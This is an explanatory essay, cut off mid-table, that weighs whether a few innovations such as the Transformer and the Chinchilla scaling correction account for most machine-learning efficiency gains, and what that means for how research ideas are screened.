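# Do a few ideas drive most machine learning progress, and how should research be screened if they do?

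## Heavy tails, the value of an idea, and the two errors of screening

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes on large collections of data. Researchers have proposed many changes to how these networks are built and trained. Few have lasted, and practitioners often credit most of the field's progress to a handful of those that did, commonly including residual connections, the Adam optimizer, normalization layers and attention. WildML's *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time*, a history that runs to 2020, lists attention, Adam and residual networks among its nine main entries and batch normalization among its honorary mentions. Such a list can't show how much each idea contributed, because an idea can stay in use for a long time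 without having a large effect.

No laboratory can test every idea at full scale, so someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. If a few ideas are worth more than all the others combined, rejecting one of them may be a bigger loss than testing hundreds of useless ones. If progress is instead the sum of many small gains, losing any single idea hardly matters, and the money spent on useless tests matters a good deal.

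### What the four innovations do

A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that training means choosing a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and tuning the parameters to make the loss small. Tuning usually relies on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.

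A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to their output, so if the layers compute F(x), the block outputs F(x) + x. The layers then have to learn only how to change the input, and if no change is useful, they can learn to output zero. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed the design because very deep networks without these connections fitted even their training data worse than shallower ones.

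*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters. For each parameter, it keeps one running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients agree from step to step therefore moves by nearly the full step size, while one whose gradients keep changing sign moves much less.

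Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network so that their average and spread stay steady as the parameters change. Batch normalization computes the average and spread of each neuron's input over a batch of training examples. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) computes these statistics over all the neurons in a layer for a single example, so the calculation doesn't depend on the batch size.

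Attention lets each position in a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, draw information directly from any other position. The network compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from each of the others, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the "values" at those positions. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard for language, had to carry information along the sequence one step at a time.

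*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, an attention-based design that uses all four. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer has a residual connection around it and layer normalization after it, and the team trained the model with Adam. That makes it hard to estimate the value of any one of the four separately.

### Putting a number on an idea

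The usual unit for comparing ideas is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) needed to reach a given performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as f(C) if the old method with compute C and the new method with compute C/f(C) reach the same performance. A method that matches its predecessor on half the compute has a gain of 2. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes this gain as, in effect, a doubling of compute for a laboratory that adopts the method and keeps its budget.

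Gains multiply because each innovation reduces the compute that remains after the others. If one innovation halves the compute and another cuts the remainder to a third, a sixth of the original is needed, and the joint gain is 6. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, log 2 + log 3 = log 6, and the log gain of an innovation is the logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. It makes sense to ask what share of progress one innovation accounts for only when the gains are expressed as a sum. For example, a tenfold gain and a twofold gain together make a twentyfold gain. Their base-10 logarithms are 1 and 0.30, so the tenfold gain accounts for 77% of the total log gain. Logarithms also compress the largest values, so a set of ideas can look far more unequal in gains than in log gains.

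Multiplying gains is a convention, however, and the gains from separate innovations do not always combine that way. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design it displaced. Multiplying the gains they had measured for the individual changes predicted a joint gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the Model T itself because the other parts no longer suit the engine. Swapping one component out of a modern design can likewise overstate that component's value.

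Their measurements for individual changes came from ablations. An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a system to see what it contributed, and its result depends on what, if anything, replaces that component. A component's removal value is the performance lost when nothing replaces it, and its replacement value is the performance lost when the best available alternative does. For example, a network without an optimizer learns nothing, so Adam's removal value is the network's entire performance, while its replacement value is only its margin over the next best optimizer. The replacement value is the relevant one for a laboratory that might have discarded Adam, provided that somebody there knew of the alternative.

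The gain can also change with the amount of compute, which is why the definition uses f(C) instead of a fixed number. An innovation whose gain changes this way is scale-dependent, and its gain is defined only at a specified scale. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach.

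Compute also doesn't capture everything that makes an idea valuable. The same team points out that some techniques save time and energy without changing the number of operations, others mainly keep training from breaking down, and instruction fine-tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses) makes a model more useful without reducing the compute needed for its original training. A ranking by compute-equivalent gain will put all of these too low.

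### How unequal values can be

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman contrasts human heights, which have a typical size, with city populations, which do not. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Which good ideas a laboratory finds matters a great deal if their value varies as widely as city populations, but little if it varies only as much as heights.

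A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. The formal condition, which Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, states, is that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which every value lies above some minimum m and

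P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, which is about 2.3 when α = 1.2 and 8 when α = 3, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Newman's exponents are larger by one, because he uses the letter for the density of the distribution and not for the chance of exceeding x.)

The share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p follows in two steps. The cut-off for the top fraction is the x at which (m/x)^α = p, so m/x = p^(1/α). And when α is above 1, the part of the total that lies above any x is (m/x)^(α−1). Putting the first into the second gives

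share of the top fraction p = p^((α−1)/α).

At α = 1.2, the exponent is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, and 0.01 to the power of one sixth is about 0.46, so the top 1% of ideas would hold about 46% of all the value. At α = 3, the exponent is two thirds and the share is about 5%. The 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the wealth, requires an α of about 1.16 by the formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the share formula fails. In a large enough sample, the few largest values then make up nearly all of the total.

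| Tail index α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Average divided by median | Growth of the best find when ideas increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 76% | 3.4 | 6.8× |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 1.9 | 4.6× |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 1.4 | 3.2× |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 1.2 | 2.2× |

The last column is based on Newman's result that the largest of n draws grows roughly like n^(1/α). At α = 1.2, a laboratory that looks at ten times as many ideas can expect its best find to be nearly seven times as valuable, compared with roughly twice as valuable at α = 3. This assumes that the laboratory recognises the best idea when it sees it.

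α is hard to estimate from a real record. Newman's formula gives a standard error of α/√n for an estimate from n values, so an estimate of 1.5 from 25 ideas has a standard error of 0.3. If α were one standard error lower, at 1.2, the top 1% would hold 46% of the total, but at 1.8 they would hold only 13%. A lopsided record also may not follow a power law. Newman's counterexamples include the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude but probably follows a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithms form a bell curve). A few famous successes are therefore weak evidence for any particular tail.

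### The rule for passing an idea

Screening uses quick tests or judgements to decide which ideas get tests that take much more time and compute. A quick test might be a short training run on a small network, and a judgement might be an experienced researcher's opinion. A false negative, or miss, is a good idea that screening rejects, and a false positive is a useless idea that it passes. A false positive wastes one large test, which then reveals the mistake, but a miss usually goes unnoticed and loses whatever the idea would have been worth.

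How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of proposed ideas that work, and partly on the test's predictive validity, which is how closely its result tracks an idea's true value in use. A small experiment can be precise, giving the same answer every time, and still have low validity if what it measures changes at full scale.

Let P be the probability that an idea works, given everything known so far, V its value if it does, and C the cost of the next test. If that test settles the matter, the rule is to pass the idea when

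P × V > C,

or, in other words, when P exceeds C/V. (If more tests would follow, their expected cost comes off V.) The result of the cheap test enters through P. Odds make the arithmetic easy here: the odds are P/(1−P), and a test result multiplies them by the chance that a working idea would produce that result, divided by the chance that a useless one would.

Even when the base rate is the same, the value of a success can determine whether an idea should pass or fail a cheap test by default. Suppose that 1% of ideas work, so an untested idea has odds of 1 to 99. If a success is worth 200 times the cost of the next test, an idea needs only a 0.5% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 199, to justify that test. The laboratory should therefore pass it unless the cheap test has cut its odds by about half. If a success is worth only 5 times the cost of the next test, the idea needs a 20% chance,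 or odds of 1 to 4, so the laboratory should reject it unless the cheap test has raised its odds about 25-fold.

Suppose a laboratory has a thousand ideas, of which 10 work, and screens them with a quick test that passes 80% of the working ideas and 10% of the useless ones. It passes 8 working ideas and 99 useless ones, and misses 2 that work. If a success is worth 200 full tests, fully testing the 107 ideas that passed returns the value of 1,600 tests. The laboratory is right not to test the 893 rejected ideas, since that would take 893 tests and return the value of only 400. If a success is worth 5 full tests, even the ideas that passed aren't worth testing, because 107 tests would return the value of 40. For screening to be useful in that case, a quick test that passes 80% of the working ideas could pass only about 3% of the useless ones.

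A weaker screening test might pass 60% of the working ideas and 30% of the useless ones. It would reject 697 ideas, 4 of which work. If each success is worth 200 full tests, trying all the rejects would take 697 full tests and return the value of 800. The laboratory would do better to ignore the rejections, even though the screening test carries some information.

Heavy tails affect this rule through V, which must be the average value of a success, not the typical value. At α = 1.2 the average is more than three times the median, so a laboratory that uses its median success for V will set the bar more than three times too high. The average is also the figure the laboratory knows least well, because for any α of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and one very large success can change the average of a long record.

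Under a fixed budget, C, the cost of a test, includes whatever else the money could have bought. One response is lean testing, which spreads the budget over more ideas and tests each one less precisely. Whether this works better than testing a few ideas precisely depends on how fast predictive validity falls as tests get cheaper.

The rule can also mislead when P and V are related. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent innovations may look modest in small experiments, and they do not rule out methods that hurt at small scale but help at large scale. If small-scale tests underrate the most valuable ideas, a test's average error rates will make it look safer than it is.

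The inputs to this arithmetic have to be estimated separately. Whether a success in machine learning is worth 5 tests or 200 depends on how much progress has come from a few great ideas rather than many small ones. That concentration also affects how much evidence a laboratory should demand before it rejects an idea, and how much before it pays for the next test.

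## The view that a few innovations account for most progress

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach takes what he calls a "great-algorithms view", that a few large changes in method produced most of the gains in how efficiently laboratories train language models, and the many other changes added little. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study he led. In its revised version, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the log gain between 2012 and 2023 that they could account for to two changes: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and a correction to how laboratories divide compute between model size and training data.

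### The estimate they set out to explain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. The formula starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and E is the loss that no model can get below. A, B, a and b are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. They use the growth rate to measure algorithmic progress.

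Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Compounding a rate of about that size from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues cite this figure for 2012 to 2023, the years the dataset covers. The figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that they never directly observed a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, in their data.

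The rate is very uncertain. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. A halving every 22 months would produce a gain of only about 30× in nine years, which would leave very little to explain. Another weakness, which Anson Ho has since conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that his formula treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues in a critique that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

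Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, first at 7.2× and then at 9.6× in the conference version. It was the largest innovation they identified, but on a log scale it accounts for only about 23% of the total gain of 22,000×. They also checked whether progress slowed after the Transformer's release, as it should have if the Transformer was a pivotal innovation followed by less important ones, and saw no clear slowdown. Their results suggest a steady stream of improvements, of which the Transformer was one of the biggest.

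### Small experiments explain less than 100×

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find that stream by experiment. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and swapped out one component at a time for an alternative. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. The results are therefore closer to measuring how a component compares with its alternative than the effect of removing it entirely.

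| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | Keeps signals steady | 1.87× |
| AdamW (a close variant of Adam) instead of SGD (stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Shapes the output of the feed-forward layers | 1.17× |
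| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Keeps signals steady with a simpler calculation | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size during training | under 1.05× |

None of these changes reached 2×, and their combined gain was smaller than the individual gains in the table would predict. The team built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the "Modern" Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the team measured only 1.33 times. The comparison with the LSTM, which covers a larger set of changes, also fell short, with a predicted gain of 21.7× and a measured gain of 7.9×. One reason is that Adam makes Transformers more efficient to train, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers,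 either SGD or RMSProp.

How concentrated progress looks at this scale depends heavily on how the team measured these joint gains. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted through training runs of many sizes. Using individual training curves instead would have given the Modern Transformer an advantage of 2.7× over the Retro version and 5.9× over the LSTM. With the fitted curves, the switch from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is worth about 6× (7.9 divided by 1.33), or 86% of the log gain. With the individual curves, it is worth 2.2× (5.9 divided by 2.7), or 44%. The small experiments therefore leave open whether the change of architecture was worth more than the later refinements combined.

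The total is much clearer. The team took estimates from other research for three things that are hard to test in small models: about 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network), about 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better tokenizers, which cut text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

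The team tested only a few components, but the many it left out seem unlikely to make up the difference. Their gains would have to multiply to 290× in a small model. The four refinements that separate the Modern Transformer from the Retro one are among the most widely used of the period, and together they gave only 2.7×, even on the more generous measurement. The less popular ideas would have had to do about a hundred times better.

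### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues propose instead that scale-dependent innovations supply most of the missing gain. To test this, they trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and Modern Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = k/C^s

where C is the training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below, and k and s are constants. The exponent s determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The refinements made since 2017 barely changed the exponent, but the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer changed it a lot.

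The difference of 0.026 between the exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow with compute. To match a Modern Transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. When the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold (10^1.39), so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. This is why the measured gap widened from 7.9× to 29× as the team lowered the target loss.

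A badly tuned LSTM would produce the same pattern, so the team searched for the best learning rate separately for each design, trying eight rates at each of 11 sizes. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version at every size. Finally, they tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, using the settings that earlier LSTM research recommended. The LSTM's best loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it, so they left it out.

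These checks rule out the most obvious mistakes, but much better settings may still exist, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap with the right settings. The field also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. If the LSTM has room for improvement, the Transformer's advantage is smaller than they estimate.

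The team trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which creates a bias in the other direction. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage over recurrent networks on texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

### From 29× to 3,360×

The 88% comes from extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the team's figure for training compute in 2023. They estimate that at that scale the Transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM, even when the Transformer is trained according to the flawed advice of its early years.

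The second large innovation corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Under that rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is more balanced. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same laboratory would train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction with Hoffmann's formula, not by experiment. At 2023 compute, they put it at 3.7×, within the range of 2× to 4× that Ho and colleagues calculated for the largest models of their time.

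All the other improvements add 2.6×. The shares follow from the logarithms:

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows together make up the 88%, a share that has varied less between versions of the study than the total has. The first version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gave 91% at the higher level of 2 × 10^23 operations. In the abstract in the conference listing, Gundlach and colleagues report a total of 6,930× and a share "close to 90%".

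The 72%, however, comes from changing a whole architecture. Switching from the team's plain one-layer LSTM adds attention, residual connections and normalization layers together, so the result could come mostly from one of them or from all three. The comparison leaves out only Adam, the fourth famous innovation, because the team trained both designs with AdamW.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest LSTM in the study used fewer than about 10^17 operations, so the team extended its curve by five orders of magnitude. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, largely accepts that some innovations gain value with scale, but calls a similar extrapolation in the first version heroic. He worries that the effect of scale may itself change with scale. The LSTM's curve could flatten or steepen between 10^17 and 10^22 operations, and the data would not show it.

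Gundlach and colleagues responded with a sensitivity analysis. They made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curve fixed to the loss they had measured at 10^16 operations. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that fixed point it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, although this version also changes the predictions for models they had trained. If the 2.6× for other improvements stays the same, the two large innovations account for about 85% to 91% of the log gain with the fixed point, and about two thirds even when the total is 17×. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the conclusion that two innovations dominate depends much less on the exact exponent. The analysis still depends on both curves keeping their shape, so it only partly addresses Ho's concern.

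Evidence from outside the study is mixed. Hernandez and Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the first version of Gundlach's study extrapolated a gain of about 91× at the compute of the original Transformer. The two figures are fairly close, given that they come from different tasks and that the 61× includes everything else that changed in those three years. They suggest that the gap kept widening over at least part of the range beyond the small experiments.

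Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at 10^22 operations far below 352×, at 8.4× with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 19.5×. Their formula explains at least some of this disagreement. It reduces the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage, so the estimated gain is almost the same at every scale, rising only from 8.4× to 9.6× when compute grows a thousandfold. If the true gain grows with compute, the formula must attribute that growth to something else, probably the calendar year. Training an LSTM with 10^20 operations or more would be the most direct test of which estimate is closer.

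### Why a single innovation can look like steady progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the method used by Ho and colleagues can count the effects of growing scale as new algorithmic progress. In his example, the Transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, and nobody invents anything in between. The method would record an extra tenfold algorithmic gain between those years, although the algorithms had not changed. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated would then mostly reflect growing budgets and the invention of the Transformer.

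This would also explain why Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown after the Transformer's release. They took the steady rate of progress as evidence against the idea that lesser innovations followed one pivotal one. But if the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows every year, their method should yield a steady rate even if the later innovations were minor.

The data from Ho and colleagues can't easily settle the matter. They acknowledge that better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, which makes the two hard to separate. They also tried versions of their formula in which the exponents could differ or change over time, as the theory of Gundlach and colleagues requires, and these predicted the data almost as well as the version they chose.

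Gundlach and colleagues use the term "reference dependence" for the general problem that the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline. The same models can therefore have more than one correct rate. The paper considers a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. Their advantage over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, in which every token uses the whole network, stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero.

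The exponents from the scaling runs show how this can happen. If a laboratory multiplies its training compute by 3.5 every year and never changes its method, its advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year. This looks like 63% annual progress, but the laboratory has no new ideas, and its models improve because it buys more compute.

A researcher who kept working at small scale would have seen far less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved by only about 20× at 10^16 operations. By comparison, hardware following Moore's law would have improved by 32× in ten years.

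The choice of baseline affects how concentrated progress appears, as well as how fast. The Transformer's 72% share depends on starting from the LSTM. If the baseline is instead an early Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, the total gain is 9.6×, which is 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction multiplied by 2.6× from everything else. The Chinchilla correction then accounts for 58% of the log gain. The evidence for extreme concentration therefore comes mostly from one event, the Transformer, and a single event is weak evidence of how often events of that size occur.

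### What the study left out

The total of 3,360× is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or a long tail of small innovations that they missed. The last possibility would weaken their view the most. But even if small innovations supplied the whole missing factor, the two large ones would still account for 72% of the log gain, down from 88%, and the Transformer alone for 59%.

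Gundlach thinks the team probably did overlook some real improvements. In his later essay, he compared the team's results with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. For 2019 to 2023, the team's experiments predict a gain of 2.85×, while the rate of improvement in the competition implies 6.77×, which is 2.4 times as large. He attributes part of this difference to tricks that work only in the competition. The full factor of 2.4 is well below the missing 6.5×.

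Forethought argues that the study could also be wrong in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20× at 10^20. Either figure would make mixture-of-experts a third large innovation. The Transformer's share of total progress would fall, but a few ideas whose value depends on scale would account for even more of the total.

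A more serious omission is that the team ran no experiments with different datasets, partly because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, which makes datasets hard to compare. They cite a large study in which one recent dataset was about 10 times as efficient as older ones, while most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better algorithms, so their 22,000× includes both. Better data, rather than better algorithms, could therefore explain part of the progress, and a factor of 10 would more than fill the gap.

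### The Transformer, plus perhaps 10×

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by listing the known improvements. He attributes progress in the core learning algorithm to the Transformer, "plus another maybe 10× since 2018", or roughly 30% a year. He treats the Chinchilla rule separately, as the correction of one mistake in an otherwise well-tuned recipe. He gets the 10× by roughly multiplying three guesses: 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for tricks they did not cover.

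This is not independent confirmation, because most of his figures come from the same study. He also says he is not an expert on the subject and has never trained a large language model. After readers pointed out innovations he had missed, he raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×. The estimate relies on a list of known improvements, so any still missing from the list would make it too low.

His account is most useful for what it excludes from the core algorithm. He sets aside methods that let models handle longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. He also sets aside better data, and changes such as training from human feedback that make a model more useful without making its training more efficient. Finally, he excludes engineering optimizations, which make better use of a particular chip or cluster. These can save a lot of money, but he argues that the savings can't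 keep multiplying for years because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

Byrnes uses this last point against a much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, they have achieved a 1.5× gain, but an outside observer sees only more chips and the same efficiency as before. Counting both the extra chips and the 1.5× would count part of the improvement twice. Byrnes admits that he is still confused about what the 4× includes, and that Amodei knows far more than he does about training these models.

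Byrnes also checked his account against a real case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy later matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering optimizations and 8× from better data. These factors do multiply to 600, but he chose them for plausibility rather than measuring them, so the case shows only that his account is possible. By his estimates, better data contributed more than better learning algorithms. The Transformer, the largest innovation on his list, played no part in the saving because GPT-2 already used it.

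Gundlach and colleagues tested only innovations introduced through 2023, because they wanted to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which ends that year. Their experiments therefore exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cite an estimate that the shift to such models was worth about as much as a 10× increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. If that estimate is right, reasoning would be the second-largest innovation, after the Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, its gain would be nearly twice as large as that of the Chinchilla correction at 2023 compute. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind these models probably also becomes more valuable with scale, but says the evidence is not conclusive.

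## The view that many small improvements account for most progress

The rival view is that progress in machine learning comes mostly from many modest improvements, and that the famous ideas get more credit than they deserve. The economist Robin Hanson argued for it in 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, as part of a long dispute about whether one AI team could suddenly get far ahead of the rest. According to Hanson, research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, and computer science and AI have so far followed the same pattern. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, and calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large packages.

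In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson uses locomotives as an example. The best locomotives haven't improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but he says the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He also thinks a big idea usually needs many smaller ones to make it work, which spreads its benefits over time.

A reader of the blog replied with the example of the first atomic bomb. It too combined many small improvements, but none affected the explosive yield until all were in place, when the yield jumped from 0 to 22 kilotons. Small improvements can therefore produce a sudden leap. Screening can also miss them, because any one of the bomb's improvements would have seemed useless if tested alone.

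Hanson's opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one large earthquake barely changes the estimate for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, the Transformer alone should barely change the estimate.

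### What citations can show

Hanson proposed using citations to test his view. If a few big advances account for an unusually large share of progress in machine learning, citations should be spread more unequally among its papers than in other fields, because bigger advances attract more citations. He cited a paper in *Science* which found that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. He predicted that citations in recent machine learning would not be much more unequal than in other fields.

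Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They measured citation inequality across 7.2 million computer science papers using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper gets them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. This counts against Hanson's belief that citation inequality stays the same over time. The figures cover computer science as a whole, so they don't show how machine learning compares with other fields.

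Even a Gini coefficient of 0.60 describes a very unequal field. The *Science* paper fitted a log-normal distribution. The Gini coefficient of that distribution is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A coefficient of 0.60 gives a σ of about 1.19, so the top 1% have a share of Φ(σ − 2.33), or 13%. A Pareto distribution with the same coefficient would give the top 1% a larger share.

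| Gini coefficient | Assumed distribution | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Log-normal | 13% | 64% |
| 0.60 | Pareto (α = 1.33) | 32% | 67% |
| 0.69 | Log-normal | 19% | 72% |
| 0.69 | Pareto (α = 1.22) | 43% | 74% |

Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. That is true of any single paper. But papers in the top 1% would still average at least 13 times as many citations as papers in the field overall, so a laboratory that measured value by citations would have good reason to worry about missing one. If other fields are heavy-tailed, machine learning could be too without being more unequal than they are.

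Citations may also be a poor measure of value. The *Science* paper describes a model in which papers that already have many citations attract more. That pattern could produce similar inequality in every field, regardless of the size of the underlying advances. Hanson considered a related possibility, that citations depend only on how an advance ranks within its field. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that patent values would be more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues interpret the rise after 2017 as a narrowing of attention, not as a sign that discoveries got bigger.

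Another problem is that laboratories leave much of their work unpublished, and unpublished ideas earn no citations. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Unpublished ideas could be hundreds of small tricks or a few large discoveries, so their absence weakens Hanson's test without favouring either side.

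### The sizes of gains inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) is a rare public description of what AI laboratories find. He wrote that every frontier AI company regularly discovers many "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. By his account, small ones of about 1.2× are frequent, medium ones of about 2× turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× appear "every once in a while".

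Whether this supports the many-small view depends on how frequent the small gains are. The base-10 logarithms of 1.2, 2 and 10 are 0.079, 0.30 and 1, so one 10× gain equals about 12.6 gains of 1.2×, or 3.3 gains of 2×. Amodei gave no counts, so the table tries three possibilities.

| 2× gains for every 10× gain | 1.2× gains for every 10× gain | Share of log gain from 10× | From 2× | From 1.2× | Time between 10× gains at 4× a year |
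|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 52% | 31% | 17% | 3.2 years |
| 3 | 13 | 34% | 31% | 35% | 4.9 years |
| 6 | 45 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 10.6 years |

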